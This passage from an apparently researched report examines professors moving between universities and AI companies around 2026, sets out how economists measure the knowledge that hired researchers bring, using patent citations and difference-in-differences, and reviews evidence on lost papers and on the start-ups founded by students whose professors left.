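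LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company and remained a professor at New York University. His joint appointment had kept the university from losing him altogether, though for most of the appointment he spent only a fifth of his working week there.

### Leaves in 2026

Many of the best-known academics at AI companies in 2026 are formally on leave. They include Tsimerman, the three economists hired between May and July, and OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, who is on leave from Duke University, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. The news site The Information listed several more moves in July, and 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* summarises them in Chinese.

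| Company | On leave | Left the university after a leave | Terms unclear or not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ronnie Chatterji, Jacob Tsimerman | | |
| Anthropic | Chad Jones, Anton Korinek | Ben Levinstein | Maissam Barkeshli |
| Google | Alexander Imas, Rahul Jain | | |
| Meta | | | Sanmi Koyejo, Bo Li |

At least seven of these ten academics started on leave or are on leave now. Reporters chose whom to name, so the proportion among all the professors who moved could be quite different.

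Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, had been on leave at Anthropic and was to give up his university post in the autumn to stay there, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026).

Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, told The Information that academics who take leave to work in industry ought to gain technical experience and insights they could not get at a university, then bring these back to their students. He doubts this cycle will continue, and expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI laboratories to stay there. He said that if he had a company's resources, he would find it very hard to go back to working with graduate students who have very little equipment.

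Sarah Soule, who heads Stanford's business school, said she worries about losing faculty to AI companies (*Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, The News International, 2026). Two of her professors, Jones and Andrew Hall, are away this year.

The need for equipment does not fully explain who returns to a university. Tsimerman can do mathematics anywhere and most economists do not need thousands of chips, but Levinstein, a philosopher, needs even less equipment and is staying. Companies also offer early access to models. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026) point out that company staff use models months before the public can. They write that AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for the median researcher for every day of human labour. Professors in any subject give up this early access when they return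 to their universities.

Fields also differ in how much a person on leave can share before returning. Companies want the public to see their economists' research. Chatterji wrote that publishing quickly lets his team help policymakers, and Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, said that its research provides better data even when the findings reflect badly on AI. An engineer who knows why a training run failed is much less likely to get permission to explain it in public. Students would have to wait for her to return, and then she could teach only what her agreement allowed. Some of what she knew might also be out of date by then. Meta, for example, automated most of its training restarts within three years of OPT-175B.

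Students are worse off while their supervisor is on leave. Before Koyejo went to Meta, he supervised a Stanford doctoral student who developed Marin's 32-billion-parameter model. When The Information reported the move, it was unclear whether he would keep teaching or go on full leave. An American doctorate in computer science takes about six years, so a two-year leave would cover a third of it. A student near the end would graduate before her supervisor returned with any knowledge from the company.

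Gonzalez's prediction should be easy to check. If universities hold to their usual limits, most leaves that began in 2026 will have ended by the autumn of 2028, and anyone could use department websites to count how many researchers are teaching again. Jurowetzki and colleagues' main analysis gives no such count for earlier years.

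## Measuring what a hired researcher brings

Economists look for the effects of a researcher's know-how on what people write down, mainly patents and papers, because the know-how itself is unwritten. Counting the professors who return from companies would not show what they brought back. Economists usually check whether a company uses a researcher's earlier published work more after hiring that researcher. The company could have read the work before the hire, so if it uses the work much more afterwards, the researcher's presence probably added something.

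### Citations before and after a move

A patent cites earlier patents that it builds on, and it names its inventors and usually the company that owns it. An inventor whose name appears on one company's patents and later on another's has presumably changed jobs. Economists can therefore use the same records to track both people and ideas.

In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) compared regions to see where knowledge from important semiconductor inventions stayed local. They found that it did so only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and tended to do so where inventors often moved between nearby companies. Engineers who changed jobs may well have carried this knowledge. But engineers in Silicon Valley also met at conferences and after work, and a comparison of regions can't distinguish between what they learned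 at those meetings and what new colleagues taught them.

Later economists compared individual patents. The simplest way is to take the patents a recruit filed before moving, find similar patents by people who stayed where they were, and count how often the recruit's new employer cites each group after the move. This exaggerates the effect of hiring, because companies tend to hire people whose work they already use. It is fairer to compare changes:

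effect = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) − (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

*M* is how many times a year the new employer cites the mover's earlier patents, and *S* is how many times a year it cites the matched patents of someone who stayed. The subscript 0 means the years before the move, and 1 means the years after it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company cited an engineer's earlier patents 2 times a year before hiring her and 9 times a year afterwards, while its citations of the stayer's matched patents rose from 1 to 3. The effect of the move is (9 − 2) − (3 − 1), or 5 extra citations a year. The rise of 2 for the stayer's patents is an estimate of how much citations of the engineer's patents would have risen anyway, perhaps because the company was expanding in that field. Comparing only the later years would give 9 − 3, or 6, because the company already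 cited the engineer's patents 1 more time a year than the stayer's before it hired her.

Only some of those 5 extra citations reflect learning by hiring. Suppose 3 of the 9 citations come from new patents on which the engineer is herself an inventor. She made those 3 by continuing her own work. Leaving them out gives (6 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 2, the number of extra citations her colleagues made.

### How much colleagues learn

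Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, did this calculation for company inventors in all fields of technology. Earlier researchers, including Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), had often assumed that a company learned whatever its recruits knew. Singh and Agrawal quote the economist Herbert Simon, who thought it important to "specify where in the organization particular knowledge is stored".

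The study used patents that each had a single inventor and were applied for between 1981 and 1990. In 3,976 cases, the inventor later moved to another company. The study matched each of these patents with one from the same year and technology class, whose inventor worked at a different company and did not move. It then counted the new employer's citations of both patents over 12 years. The table gives the average number of citations per 1,000 patents a year.

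| Patents cited by the new employer | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' earlier patents | 14.0 | 39.6 | +25.6 |
| Matched patents of inventors who stayed | 5.1 | 6.1 | +1.0 |

The difference between the two changes is 24.6. The new employers were already citing the recruits' patents almost three times as often as the matched ones before the move, and cited them more than six times as often after it. Singh and Agrawal estimate the effect at 28.3, or 202 percent of the recruits' starting figure, after adjusting for the age of each patent and for lasting differences between patents. The journal version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), gives 219 percent.

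These percentages are large partly because the starting figure is tiny. Even at the higher rate, a company cites any one of a recruit's earlier patents about once in 25 years. Fewer than 2 percent of the observations, each covering one patent in one year, include any citation, so the average depends on the few patents that companies cited.

Citations of the recruits' patents had begun to rise in the two years before the move, so some companies may already have been turning to these ideas. Singh and Agrawal therefore matched the patents again, this time also on how often companies had cited them before the move, how experienced the inventor was and how long the patent office had taken to grant the patent. They found matches for 2,543 of the recruits' patents. The early rise disappeared, as it should after matching on earlier citations, and the effect hardly changed, at 29.6 extra citations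 per 1,000 patents a year.

They then worked out who had made those extra citations:

| Inventors of the citing patent | Extra citations | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The recruit, alone or with others | 13.5 | 46% |
| People who had already shared a patent with the recruit | 6.6 | 22% |
| Others at the company | 9.5 | 32% |

People other than the recruit thus made 54 percent of the extra citations. Their share was only 41 percent in the raw averages of the larger, more loosely matched sample, so "about half" is a safer estimate. A company that treats every extra citation as learning by hiring therefore overstates what its other staff have learned by a factor of about two.

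Singh and Agrawal also followed citations of the recruits' earlier patents in two-year steps before and after the move, a design called an event study. Citations jumped just after the move and stayed high. The share made by the recruits themselves fell slowly and stayed above a third for at least eight years. A company that hires someone for her ideas may therefore depend on her for a long time, which gives her more bargaining power over pay.

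This doesn't necessarily mean the company failed to spread the know-how. Inventors usually go on developing their own ideas, and their colleagues have other work to do. Singh and Agrawal point out that sharing knowledge takes time, and that managers should push for more of it only if they have reason to think their staff share too little.

The split also undercounts learning. If a recruit and three colleagues file a patent that cites the recruit's earlier work, it counts as the recruit's own citation, even though the three colleagues may have learned a good deal from working beside the recruit. The people in the middle row of the table were also in a good position to learn things that aren't written down. The bottom row therefore measures only the spread of ideas beyond the recruit's immediate circle, so the true share of learning is probably higher than 32 percent.

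### What a citation misses

A patent citation shows that someone used an idea already in print. A company may cite a recruit's patents more often because she taught her colleagues how to make the inventions work, or only because she told them the patents existed. Only the teaching transfers tacit knowledge, but the citation data look the same in both cases.

Some patent citations don't reflect any use of the cited work. Lawyers add some to avoid disputes, and patent examiners add others that the inventor may never have seen. Singh and Agrawal could not remove the examiners' citations because no machine-readable record of them existed for the years they studied. They rely on earlier research that found that citations track real flows of knowledge fairly well in large samples. That finding gives some support to an average over thousands of patents, but not to a measurement of a single recruit.

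Much of the know-how described so far, such as greasing a silk thread or judging that a training run won't recover, would never produce a citation. The method also counts only work from before the move. Frank Seide's team at Microsoft reused the training recipe that George Dahl had helped develop on the voice-search project after he arrived. A count of citations of Dahl's earlier Toronto papers could have missed it.

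Singh and Agrawal can detect a move only if the inventor files patents at both companies. Their data therefore leave out recruits who stop inventing to run a team and spend their days teaching it what they know.

The subtraction can also remove part of what a recruit contributed. In the more closely matched sample, companies cited even the stayers' patents more often after the hire, by 9.2 citations per 1,000 patents a year, and the recruits made about two-fifths of these. Singh and Agrawal speculate that a recruit improves the company's absorptive capacity for a whole field. If so, the hire caused some of the increase in citations to stayers' patents, and the formula subtracts it.

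Moving also changes what AI researchers produce, which makes their contribution harder to measure. Dinlersoz and Goldschlag (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records and found that those who move to industry publish less and patent more. A recruit who files more patents has more chances to cite her own earlier work, so citations to it could rise even if her colleagues learn nothing. A count based on papers would have the opposite problem, since it would miss some of the work of a recruit who stops publishing.

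### Inventors and recruits from universities

Singh and Agrawal studied moves between companies. In an earlier article, from 2006, Agrawal studied inventions licensed from MIT. A company that licenses a university's patent gets the right to use the invention, and may also pay the inventor to help. All the licensees therefore had the codified knowledge, but they differed in how much they involved the inventor. In a sample of just over a hundred licences, companies that engaged the inventor were more likely to bring the invention to market, and did so more successfully.

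The inventors supplied what Agrawal called latent knowledge, which might include knowing which experiments had failed. It is close to Collins's relational tacit knowledge, since someone could have written it down. The companies did not need to hire the inventor to get it. But a company that takes the trouble to involve an inventor may also care more about the product, and this could account for part of its success.

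Kaiser and colleagues (2018) studied hires by combining Danish patent records with official employment records. Former university researchers contributed more to their new employer's patenting than recent graduates or recruits from other companies did, though this depended on the company having hired such researchers before. This suggests that academics bring something new graduates lack. The result is weaker evidence about what their colleagues learn from them, because a company's patents include the recruit's own.

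Neither study is specifically about AI, and both measure success by patents or products. Those measures would miss much of what Tsimerman or the economists hired in 2026 might contribute.

### AI workers who move between companies

Economists who study AI workers have mostly switched from citations to job histories. The company Revelio Labs collects these histories from online professional profiles, and two research teams have used its records to study whether companies do better when they hire AI workers from particular places.

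In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) identified about 1.2 million AI workers from keywords in their job titles and descriptions. They scored each of 3,502 publicly traded American companies by the share of staff who worked on AI at the firms it recruited AI workers from, averaged across those recruits. A company that hired three AI workers from a firm where 2 percent of the staff worked on AI, and one from a firm where 10 percent did, would score 4 percent. They then tested whether companies with higher scores sold more than others in the same industry with similar staff, equipment and materials.

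Companies with higher scores sold slightly more, and a doubling of the score went with roughly a third of a percent more sales. Wang and colleagues point out that AI workers made up only about 0.2 percent of the workforce. They estimate that, relative to the number of workers, the effect was two to three times as large as economists had found for information technology workers in general.

Wang and colleagues first compared companies without controlling for lasting differences between them. A well-run company may both sell more and attract people from better places, which would make it look as if the recruits had made it productive. To address this, they used differences between American states in how strictly courts enforce non-compete agreements, contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor. Enforcement affects who can move but does not depend on how good the hiring company is. The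 effect remained positive and became larger, though they draw conclusions only from its direction.

Wang and colleagues found that the gains came mainly from recruits whose former employers had "flat" hierarchies. They think that people in such companies do more varied work and so learn more that is useful elsewhere. But they measure flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of levels of rank, and they recognise at most 12 levels. A company with 60,000 employees and 12 levels scores 5,000, while a start-up with 40 employees and 4 levels scores 10. Their flat companies are therefore mostly big ones, and the finding may mean that companies gain more by hiring AI workers from large employers.

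The other study, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covers publicly traded companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The team ranked companies with PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. A company scores highly if it attracts AI workers from other high-scoring companies. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they compared each company with itself over time.

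When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its market value, including its debt, was 2.3 percent higher the next year than expected from its workforce and assets. Li and colleagues also ran an event study of 136 companies whose rank had jumped, matching each with a similar company whose rank had not. The companies that jumped were later worth about 10 percent more than their matches, though the margin of error ranged from almost zero to about 20 percent. Their revenue also rose, but their profit showed no clear gain.

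Investors may have valued the recruits' know-how, but they may also have liked the company for the same reasons the recruits did, such as a promising new product. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that financial results do not directly measure the transfer of knowledge. Their data also leave out universities and private companies, so a professor who joined Google would not count, nor would anyone who moved between Google and OpenAI.

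They also found that hiring had become more concentrated. The top tenth of recruiting companies took 73 percent of the AI workers who moved in 2022, up from 56 percent in 2010. This makes it harder to measure what those companies gain, because few other companies are similar enough for comparison.

### What academics and company researchers do differently

A researcher who moves between a university and a company can teach new colleagues something only if the two places work differently. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. They sorted the papers by whether the authors all worked at universities, all worked in industry, or came from both.

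Industry teams had more influence. Their papers from 2015 were 74 percent more likely than those of academic teams to be among the most cited 10 percent. Academic teams were more original, at least as measured by how unusual a paper's combination of cited works is. In 2020, the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high on this measure as the median industry paper.

Mixed teams were cited the most, though their lead shrank once Liang and colleagues allowed for team size and seniority. They were less original than academic teams, which suggests that working together is not enough to pass on each side's habits. Their work depended largely on who led them. In this field the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author is usually the senior one. When both came from industry, the paper tended to be influential and conventional, like an industry paper. The most unusual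 combinations appeared in papers with a first author from industry and a last author from a university, which suggests that the senior person's habits matter a good deal for originality.

This fits the idea that researchers take their way of working with them when they move and that colleagues on a single project don't easily pick it up. But companies and universities may also choose different projects to work on together. Liang and colleagues say that they did not account for mobility and that most industry researchers trained at universities. They classify a professor who joined Google last year as an industry author, whatever habits she brought. Their comparison can therefore understate the difference that training makes between the two sides, or credit industry with something that academics brought there.

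In *Academic Entrepreneurs and Market Opportunities in Artificial Intelligence*, Chattopadhyay, Honore and Won studied 1,023 AI start-ups. Those with at least one academic founder had technology with 13 percent more market opportunities, meaning uses the company could pursue in different markets. The figure accounts for the company's age and patents and the founders' education and business experience, among other things.

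Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute this to how academics choose problems. A computer scientist told them that his group had spent over a decade on ways to determine locations inside buildings, where satellite signals don't work well. The group tried radio, Bluetooth, sound, motion sensors and Wi-Fi, and many industries now use solutions to this problem, for example in indoor robots. Someone at a warehouse company might have solved it only for that company's buildings. Universities reward the broader approach because colleagues in other departments can understand and cite the result.

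Choosing a problem in this way is a skill, and the data on founders with doctorates suggest that people can lose it. Start-ups with a founder who had a doctorate but had never been an academic also had more market opportunities, but the advantage shrank the longer that founder had worked in industry. The skill may fade without practice, or people who leave industry soon after their doctorate to start a company may have been different from the beginning. Researchers would need to observe the same people repeatedly to distinguish between these explanations.

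Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that start-ups with more market opportunities also had higher valuations, though a young company can easily try to pursue too many. Their study does not show whether employees learned to choose problems as the academic founder did or just worked on the problems the founder had chosen.

### The people who move are unusual

All these estimates depend on comparing people or companies with similar ones, which are hard to find in AI because companies compete for a small group of exceptional people. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, cite a model based on nearly seven million papers. It estimated that young, highly cited researchers were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the next year as ten-year veterans with an average number of citations.

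Matching on past citations deals with only part of this. Two researchers may have the same number of citations when only one is becoming famous. A company is more likely to hire that researcher, and would have cited her increasingly often even if she had turned the job down. In the invented example above, the stayer's patents gained 2 citations a year. If the engineer's patents would have gained 4 without the move, the true effect is 3 rather than 5.

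A company's plans can also make a hire look more influential than it was. Suppose a company decides to build its products around neural networks. It hires a specialist and tells its existing engineers to read everything on the subject, including the specialist's papers. Citations to those papers jump in the year of the hire, though the specialist may have had nothing to do with it. Singh and Agrawal accept that their method can't rule this out, and prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of a recruit's ideas. The problem is probably worse in AI than in most of the fields Singh and Agrawal studied, because many companies took up deep learning within a few years of one another after 2012.

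The closer matching had a drawback here too, because more than a third of the recruits' patents had no close match, and these were the ones the new employer had cited most before the move. The better-matched sample therefore provides the least evidence about the recruits a company wanted most, who are the kind AI companies now pay millions for. It also includes only people whom companies chose to hire. If companies hire the most useful people first, the next recruit will bring less than the average past recruit.

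Some errors make the effect of a move look too small. Academics who stay at a university often consult for companies, as Carver Mead did for Intel. If the matched stayer is advising the same company that hired the mover, the company learns from both, so subtracting the stayer's effect from the mover's understates what the company learned from the mover.

Economists can better measure what a hire brings if something other than talent or company plans decides who moves. Singh and Agrawal suggest using workplace closures or changes in non-compete law. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, use a leading AI conference's decisions on which papers to accept. In their data on 150,000 computer science researchers, publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology company more strongly than a move to a university. Among papers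 of similar quality, acceptance is partly luck, so some researchers get a push towards industry that equally good researchers do not. However, acceptance also brings a paper more readers, including at the company that hires its author, so it would be hard to use in studies that count citations.

Miserocchi and colleagues, like Dinlersoz and Goldschlag, track large numbers of individual AI researchers from job to job. Measuring what recruits teach would require tracking their new coworkers as well. Nobody seems to have done this yet for academics who join AI companies.

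A large round of layoffs would be a good place to start, because people who are dismissed have to look for new jobs whether or not another company plans to use their ideas. Wang and colleagues mention that Meta dismissed more than 600 people from its AI division in October 2025. An economist could find out where they went and count how often their new colleagues cited their earlier papers, excluding citations in papers the recruit co-wrote. The test would be imperfect, because Meta decided whom to dismiss and the new employers decided whom to hire.

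## What universities and the public lose when researchers leave

When a professor takes a job at a company, her students lose a teacher, and researchers elsewhere lose any papers she would have written. People who warn of a brain drain argue that knowledge in a university reaches anyone who reads the papers or takes the course, while knowledge in a company reaches mainly its own staff. Economists have tried to measure the loss by counting what researchers publish after they leave and by following the students they leave behind.

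### How many leave, and how many return

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, by Ufuk Akcigit, Craig Chikis, Emin Dinlersoz and Nathan Goldschlag, provides the fullest American count. Using a large database of academic papers, they counted people as AI researchers if they had published more in AI or a neighbouring field, such as data science, than in any other. They then matched these researchers by name, employer and location to the payroll records that American employers file for unemployment insurance, and so obtained the jobs and pay of 42,000 people between 2001 and 2021. Unlike the employers listed on papers, payroll records still cover people who stop publishing, as long as they hold a job in the United States.

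Over the 2010s and early 2020s, the share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2 percent to 3.4 percent. At the higher rate, about 16 percent of a group of researchers would leave within five years. Most of those who left were young. In 2021, 6.6 percent of researchers under 40 left, compared with 1.1 percent of those 40 or over. Among the younger group, the increase after 2017 came from moves to companies that were more than 20 years old and had over 1,000 staff, while moves to other employers stayed level.

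Pay is one reason researchers leave for industry. In 2015 dollars, the best-paid 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned at least $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.9 million in 2021. The threshold for the top 1 percent in universities rose only from $301,000 to $392,000.

About 70 percent of leavers were still in industry five years later. The rest had presumably returned to a university or disappeared from the payroll records, for example by moving abroad. Returning was therefore fairly common. This doesn't contradict Joey Gonzalez's prediction that most of his colleagues now on leave at AI laboratories will stay there, because most of the leavers in the study were probably not professors.

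Akcigit and colleagues count people as researchers from their first paper, and many doctoral students are on a university's payroll as teaching or research assistants. A student who publishes a paper, graduates and joins Google can therefore count as a researcher leaving academia, although her university may never have expected to keep her. Such cases probably explain part of the gap between the age groups.

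"Industry" here means every employer outside higher education, including hospitals and non-profit institutes, and leavers over 45 often went into health care. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the competition for researchers that followed, so current rates may be quite different.

Some academics work for a company without leaving their university. Among AI researchers whose main job was at a university, the share who also held a job outside higher education rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021. Income from these second jobs rose from 6.3 to 7.6 percent of the group's earnings. Among researchers in all fields, neither figure changed much. The true shares are higher, because these figures come from payroll records, which leave out fees paid to independent consultants.

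The study also leaves out some joint appointments because it assigns each person to their highest-paying job. Yann LeCun, who worked mostly at Facebook, would presumably count as having left New York University altogether.

### How success draws young researchers away

Universities lose many AI researchers before appointing them as professors. Miserocchi and colleagues looked at where PhD graduates who had published at computer science conferences were working three years after graduating. Of those who graduated in 2005, 26 percent had tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent professorship, and 5 percent worked at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft. Of the 2020 graduates, 15 percent had tenure-track posts and 11 percent worked at those companies.

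These graduates may simply have preferred company jobs. To measure how much companies were responding to academic success, Miserocchi and colleagues used the decisions of ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Luck plays a large part in such decisions. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had some papers judged twice in 2014, 60 percent of those accepted the first time were rejected the second.

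ICLR has no fixed pass mark, so the study could not just compare authors on either side of a cutoff. Instead, it estimated each author's chance of acceptance, *p*, from the reviewers' scores and the author's age, education, earlier jobs and publications. It then gave each rejected author a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), which makes the rejected group closely resemble the accepted one. A rejected author with an 80 percent chance of acceptance gets a weight of 4, and one with a 20 percent chance gets a weight of 0.25.

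Acceptance raised an author's chance of working at one of the six companies by 2.9 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. For students and postdoctoral researchers, the increase was 9.4 points after three years. For other academics, it was only about 2 points. Among students and postdoctoral researchers, only men had a lasting increase in their chance of a company job, while women became more likely to get a tenure-track post, at least for the first two years.

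The accepted papers still had slightly better average scores after the weighting, 6.54 against 6.16 out of 10, so the estimates may partly reflect quality. Even so, they suggest that companies hire people partly for their success in a system that universities run. A university may lose a young researcher just after she has shown promise, when it has done most of her training and she has done little teaching in return.

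### What happens to their papers

To measure what leavers publish, Akcigit and colleagues ran an event study of people who left universities between 2004 and 2018. They compared the leavers with people who moved between universities, rather than people who stayed. Changing jobs takes time and may reflect ambition or dissatisfaction, and this comparison removes whatever is common to everyone who moves. They also limited comparisons to people of the same age in the same field and year.

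Their model works with the natural logarithm of the expected number of papers or patents a year. To turn one of its coefficients into a percentage, one raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient and subtracts 1. Three years after the move, the coefficient for papers is −1.04:

exp(−1.04) − 1 ≈ 0.35 − 1 = −0.65

Researchers who left universities wrote about 65 percent fewer papers than they would have if their output had changed by the same proportion as that of people who moved between universities.

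| Years after the move | Papers: coefficient | Papers: change | Patents: coefficient | Patents: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.29 | −25% | 1.23 | +242% |
| 1 | −0.68 | −49% | 2.59 | +1,233% |
| 2 | −0.90 | −59% | 2.00 | +639% |
| 3 | −1.04 | −65% | 1.84 | +530% |

The estimate for papers is fairly precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 57 to 71 percent fewer. The estimate for patents is much less precise, since three years after the move, leavers could have been getting anywhere from about 2 to 18 times as many as expected.

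The percentage increases in patents also look huge because leavers started with very few. Before moving, they averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year. From that baseline, the changes amount to about 1.35 fewer papers and 0.3 more patents a year, or roughly four papers lost for every patent gained. Many leavers stopped publishing altogether. The chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, from 65 percent.

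The two groups had followed similar trends before they moved, but people who moved between universities published more, at 3.39 papers a year. Those who left may therefore have cared less about publishing to begin with, and might have slowed down even if they had stayed in universities.

The event study also covers only lasting departures. It includes only researchers who spent four years at universities before the move and four outside them, starting with the year of the move. It would exclude someone who returned after two years' leave, so the result is weak evidence about the professors who went on leave in 2026, unless they stay away.

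Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar drop using different data. They compared people who moved to one of the six large companies with people who moved into tenure-track posts, and counted their papers at 89 computer science conferences. Five years later, those at the companies published 57 percent fewer papers than expected, with a fall of 46 percent for AI papers and 65 percent for other computer science papers. This part of the study does not use the luck of conference decisions, so differences between people who choose companies and those who choose universities could still affect the result.

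Both studies probably overstate how much less research an individual does after leaving a university. A new professor usually recruits doctoral students and puts her name on papers they write together. As her laboratory grows, her paper count can rise even if she does no more research herself. Since both studies compare leavers with people in universities, a leaver's output would appear to have fallen by 50 percent if it stayed the same while her counterpart's doubled. But the company group's output also fell well below its own earlier level, so growing university laboratories can't explain the whole gap.

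Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year because researchers choose these companies over academic posts. The loss is only about a tenth of an AI paper per person each year, but it is summed over more than 10,000 people. They caution that researchers may publish unusually fast while trying to get hired, which would exaggerate the later fall. On the other hand, those whose output was already rising quickly might have published even more at a university.

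A bigger problem is that universities have a limited number of posts. If a department's first choice goes to Google, the department can hire its second choice, who also writes papers. The public then loses only the difference between what the two would have written. The figure of 1,050 would be right only if universities could have employed all the leavers without turning anyone else away.

### Whether the remaining papers are better or worse

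Publishing fewer papers might matter little if few people would have read the missing ones, but the evidence on this is mixed. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), Roman Jurowetzki and three colleagues used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, to follow AI researchers into industry. After the move, the researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential.

Miserocchi and colleagues found that after researchers moved to one of the six companies, their published work changed differently in AI than in other subjects. Their figures suggest that, five years after the move, about 109 fewer researchers in every thousand published work in a given year that was cited within three years. But about 4 more in every thousand published AI work that ranked among the most cited tenth, a rise of half from the earlier 8 in every thousand. In other areas of computer science,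 about 4 fewer in every thousand published work that ranked that highly.

Both studies can be right. A researcher who used to write five respectable papers a year may now write one, with better equipment and a larger team, and that paper may be highly influential. The average influence of a group's papers can fall while its best AI papers become more influential. The studies also cover moves to different employers, and the six companies are among the richest in the field.

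Some of the decline in influence might have happened without a move. Companies tend to hire people whose recent work has attracted attention, and few researchers can stay at their peak indefinitely. The fall in novelty is harder to dismiss, because Liang and colleagues also found industry teams less original than academic ones.

The subjects in which researchers publish less after leaving also matter to the public. Within AI, publication fell most in computer vision and general AI research after researchers moved to one of the six companies, and least in language processing. Outside AI, some of the largest falls were in databases, robotics and security. Miserocchi and colleagues worry that fewer independent researchers will be left to check whether a surgical robot is reliable or whether a company protects personal data. A company's own specialists may know more about its systems than any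 outsider, but they have less freedom to publish the flaws in those systems.

### What a count of papers misses

Readers lose out when a researcher publishes fewer papers, but the drop does not show that she is passing on less knowledge. Papers contain codified knowledge, and a researcher who publishes nothing for three years at a company may be working beside engineers, showing them how she tells a promising experiment from a lucky one. She would then be passing on more tacit knowledge while publishing less. Ken Thompson's year at Berkeley would probably also look unproductive if judged by publications.

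Companies increasingly limit what their staff can publish, so a researcher with a gap in their publication list may be writing as much as before, but only for colleagues. Patents make up for a little of this because anyone can read them, but others need permission to use the invention while the patent is in force.

Paper counts can understate the loss in another way. Readers often need more than the paper, like the laser builders who telephoned the people who had written a detailed article. A professor can usually answer their questions, but if she has moved to a company, she may not be allowed to, even if her old papers are still online.

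Paper counts also leave out teaching, through which a university passes on most of its tacit knowledge. Measuring what students lose requires looking at what they do later.

### Students whose professors left

In 2019, Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, asked "who will train the next generation of innovators" in AI if companies kept hiring the leading scholars. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) tried to answer a version of his question by counting the start-ups that students founded after their professors left.

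A study of LinkedIn profiles found that 211 AI professors left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 joined companies and 62 founded their own. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22, more than anyone else, and Carnegie Mellon lost the most, with 16. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. The professors who left in 2018 accounted for an average of 19 percent of the citations to AI professors at their universities. The study counts joint appointments as departures, and about a third of the 211 kept a university post.

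Gofman and Jin then looked at people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018, 504 of whom later founded AI start-ups. For each university and graduating year, they calculated the share of AI professors who had left one to three years earlier and the share who had left four to six years earlier. They compared each university with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all universities in the same year.

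The clearest effect came from tenured professors who had left four to six years before the students graduated. When the yearly share of AI professors leaving in this way rose by one standard deviation (1.2 percentage points), the number of students who later founded start-ups fell by nearly 5 percent. Their start-ups also raised about 20 percent less early funding, a drop of $1.66 million from an average of $8.32 million.

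The effect is small in absolute terms, at roughly one fewer AI founder in every 13 graduating years for an average university. A typical university produced only 0.67 AI founders a year, and in many years none. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, Gofman and Jin added one to each count before taking logarithms, so the percentage applies to the number of founders plus one.

The negative effect was largest among students with master's degrees or doctorates, and indistinguishable from zero among those with only a bachelor's degree. The effect was also much larger when the departing professor worked on deep learning, and when tenured professors left one of the ten best computer science departments. Departures of untenured professors had no clear effect, perhaps because some had failed to get tenure and most had supervised fewer students.

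### Whether lost knowledge is the reason

Gofman and Jin think the students founded fewer companies because they had learned less about AI. They reach this conclusion mainly by arguing against other explanations.

- **Professors may have hired their best students.** If so, the students who knew them should have been the most affected, but the effect on the number of founders was weaker for recent departures. Nor did fewer students found companies when professors' own start-ups had raised more money.
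- **Good students may have gone elsewhere.** Gofman and Jin counted new doctoral students who won prestigious fellowships and found no sign that universities attracted fewer of them after professors left.
- **Students may have lost introductions to investors.** A professor probably knows local investors best, but 87 percent of the founders set up in a different city from their university, and these founders were the more affected.
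- **Something else may have gone wrong at the university or in its city.** That should also have reduced the number of other information technology start-ups, and Gofman and Jin found no significant fall.

The last argument is the weakest. For tenured departures four to six years earlier, the coefficient is −3.9 for AI founders and −3.0 for other technology founders. The second estimate is so imprecise that it isn't statistically different from zero or clearly different from −3.9. Both kinds of founder could therefore have become rarer for the same reason, such as a decline in the whole department.

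The timing of the departures is better evidence, though it is less clear for doctoral students. Gofman and Jin say the earlier departures happened before the students enrolled, so the students never met the professor. This is right for most master's students, whose courses last a year or two. But doctoral students stay much longer, so many would have lost the professor early in their training. They would still have missed most of what the professor could teach, but they could also have lost a supervisor, a research group or access to equipment.

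The results on funding are less clear. They come from only 238 pairs of founders and start-ups, and recent departures of tenured professors were also associated with a fall in funding of about 17 percent. The fall disappeared when Gofman and Jin excluded master's students, who may have arrived after even these departures. That fits their explanation, but so few start-ups are weak evidence for it.

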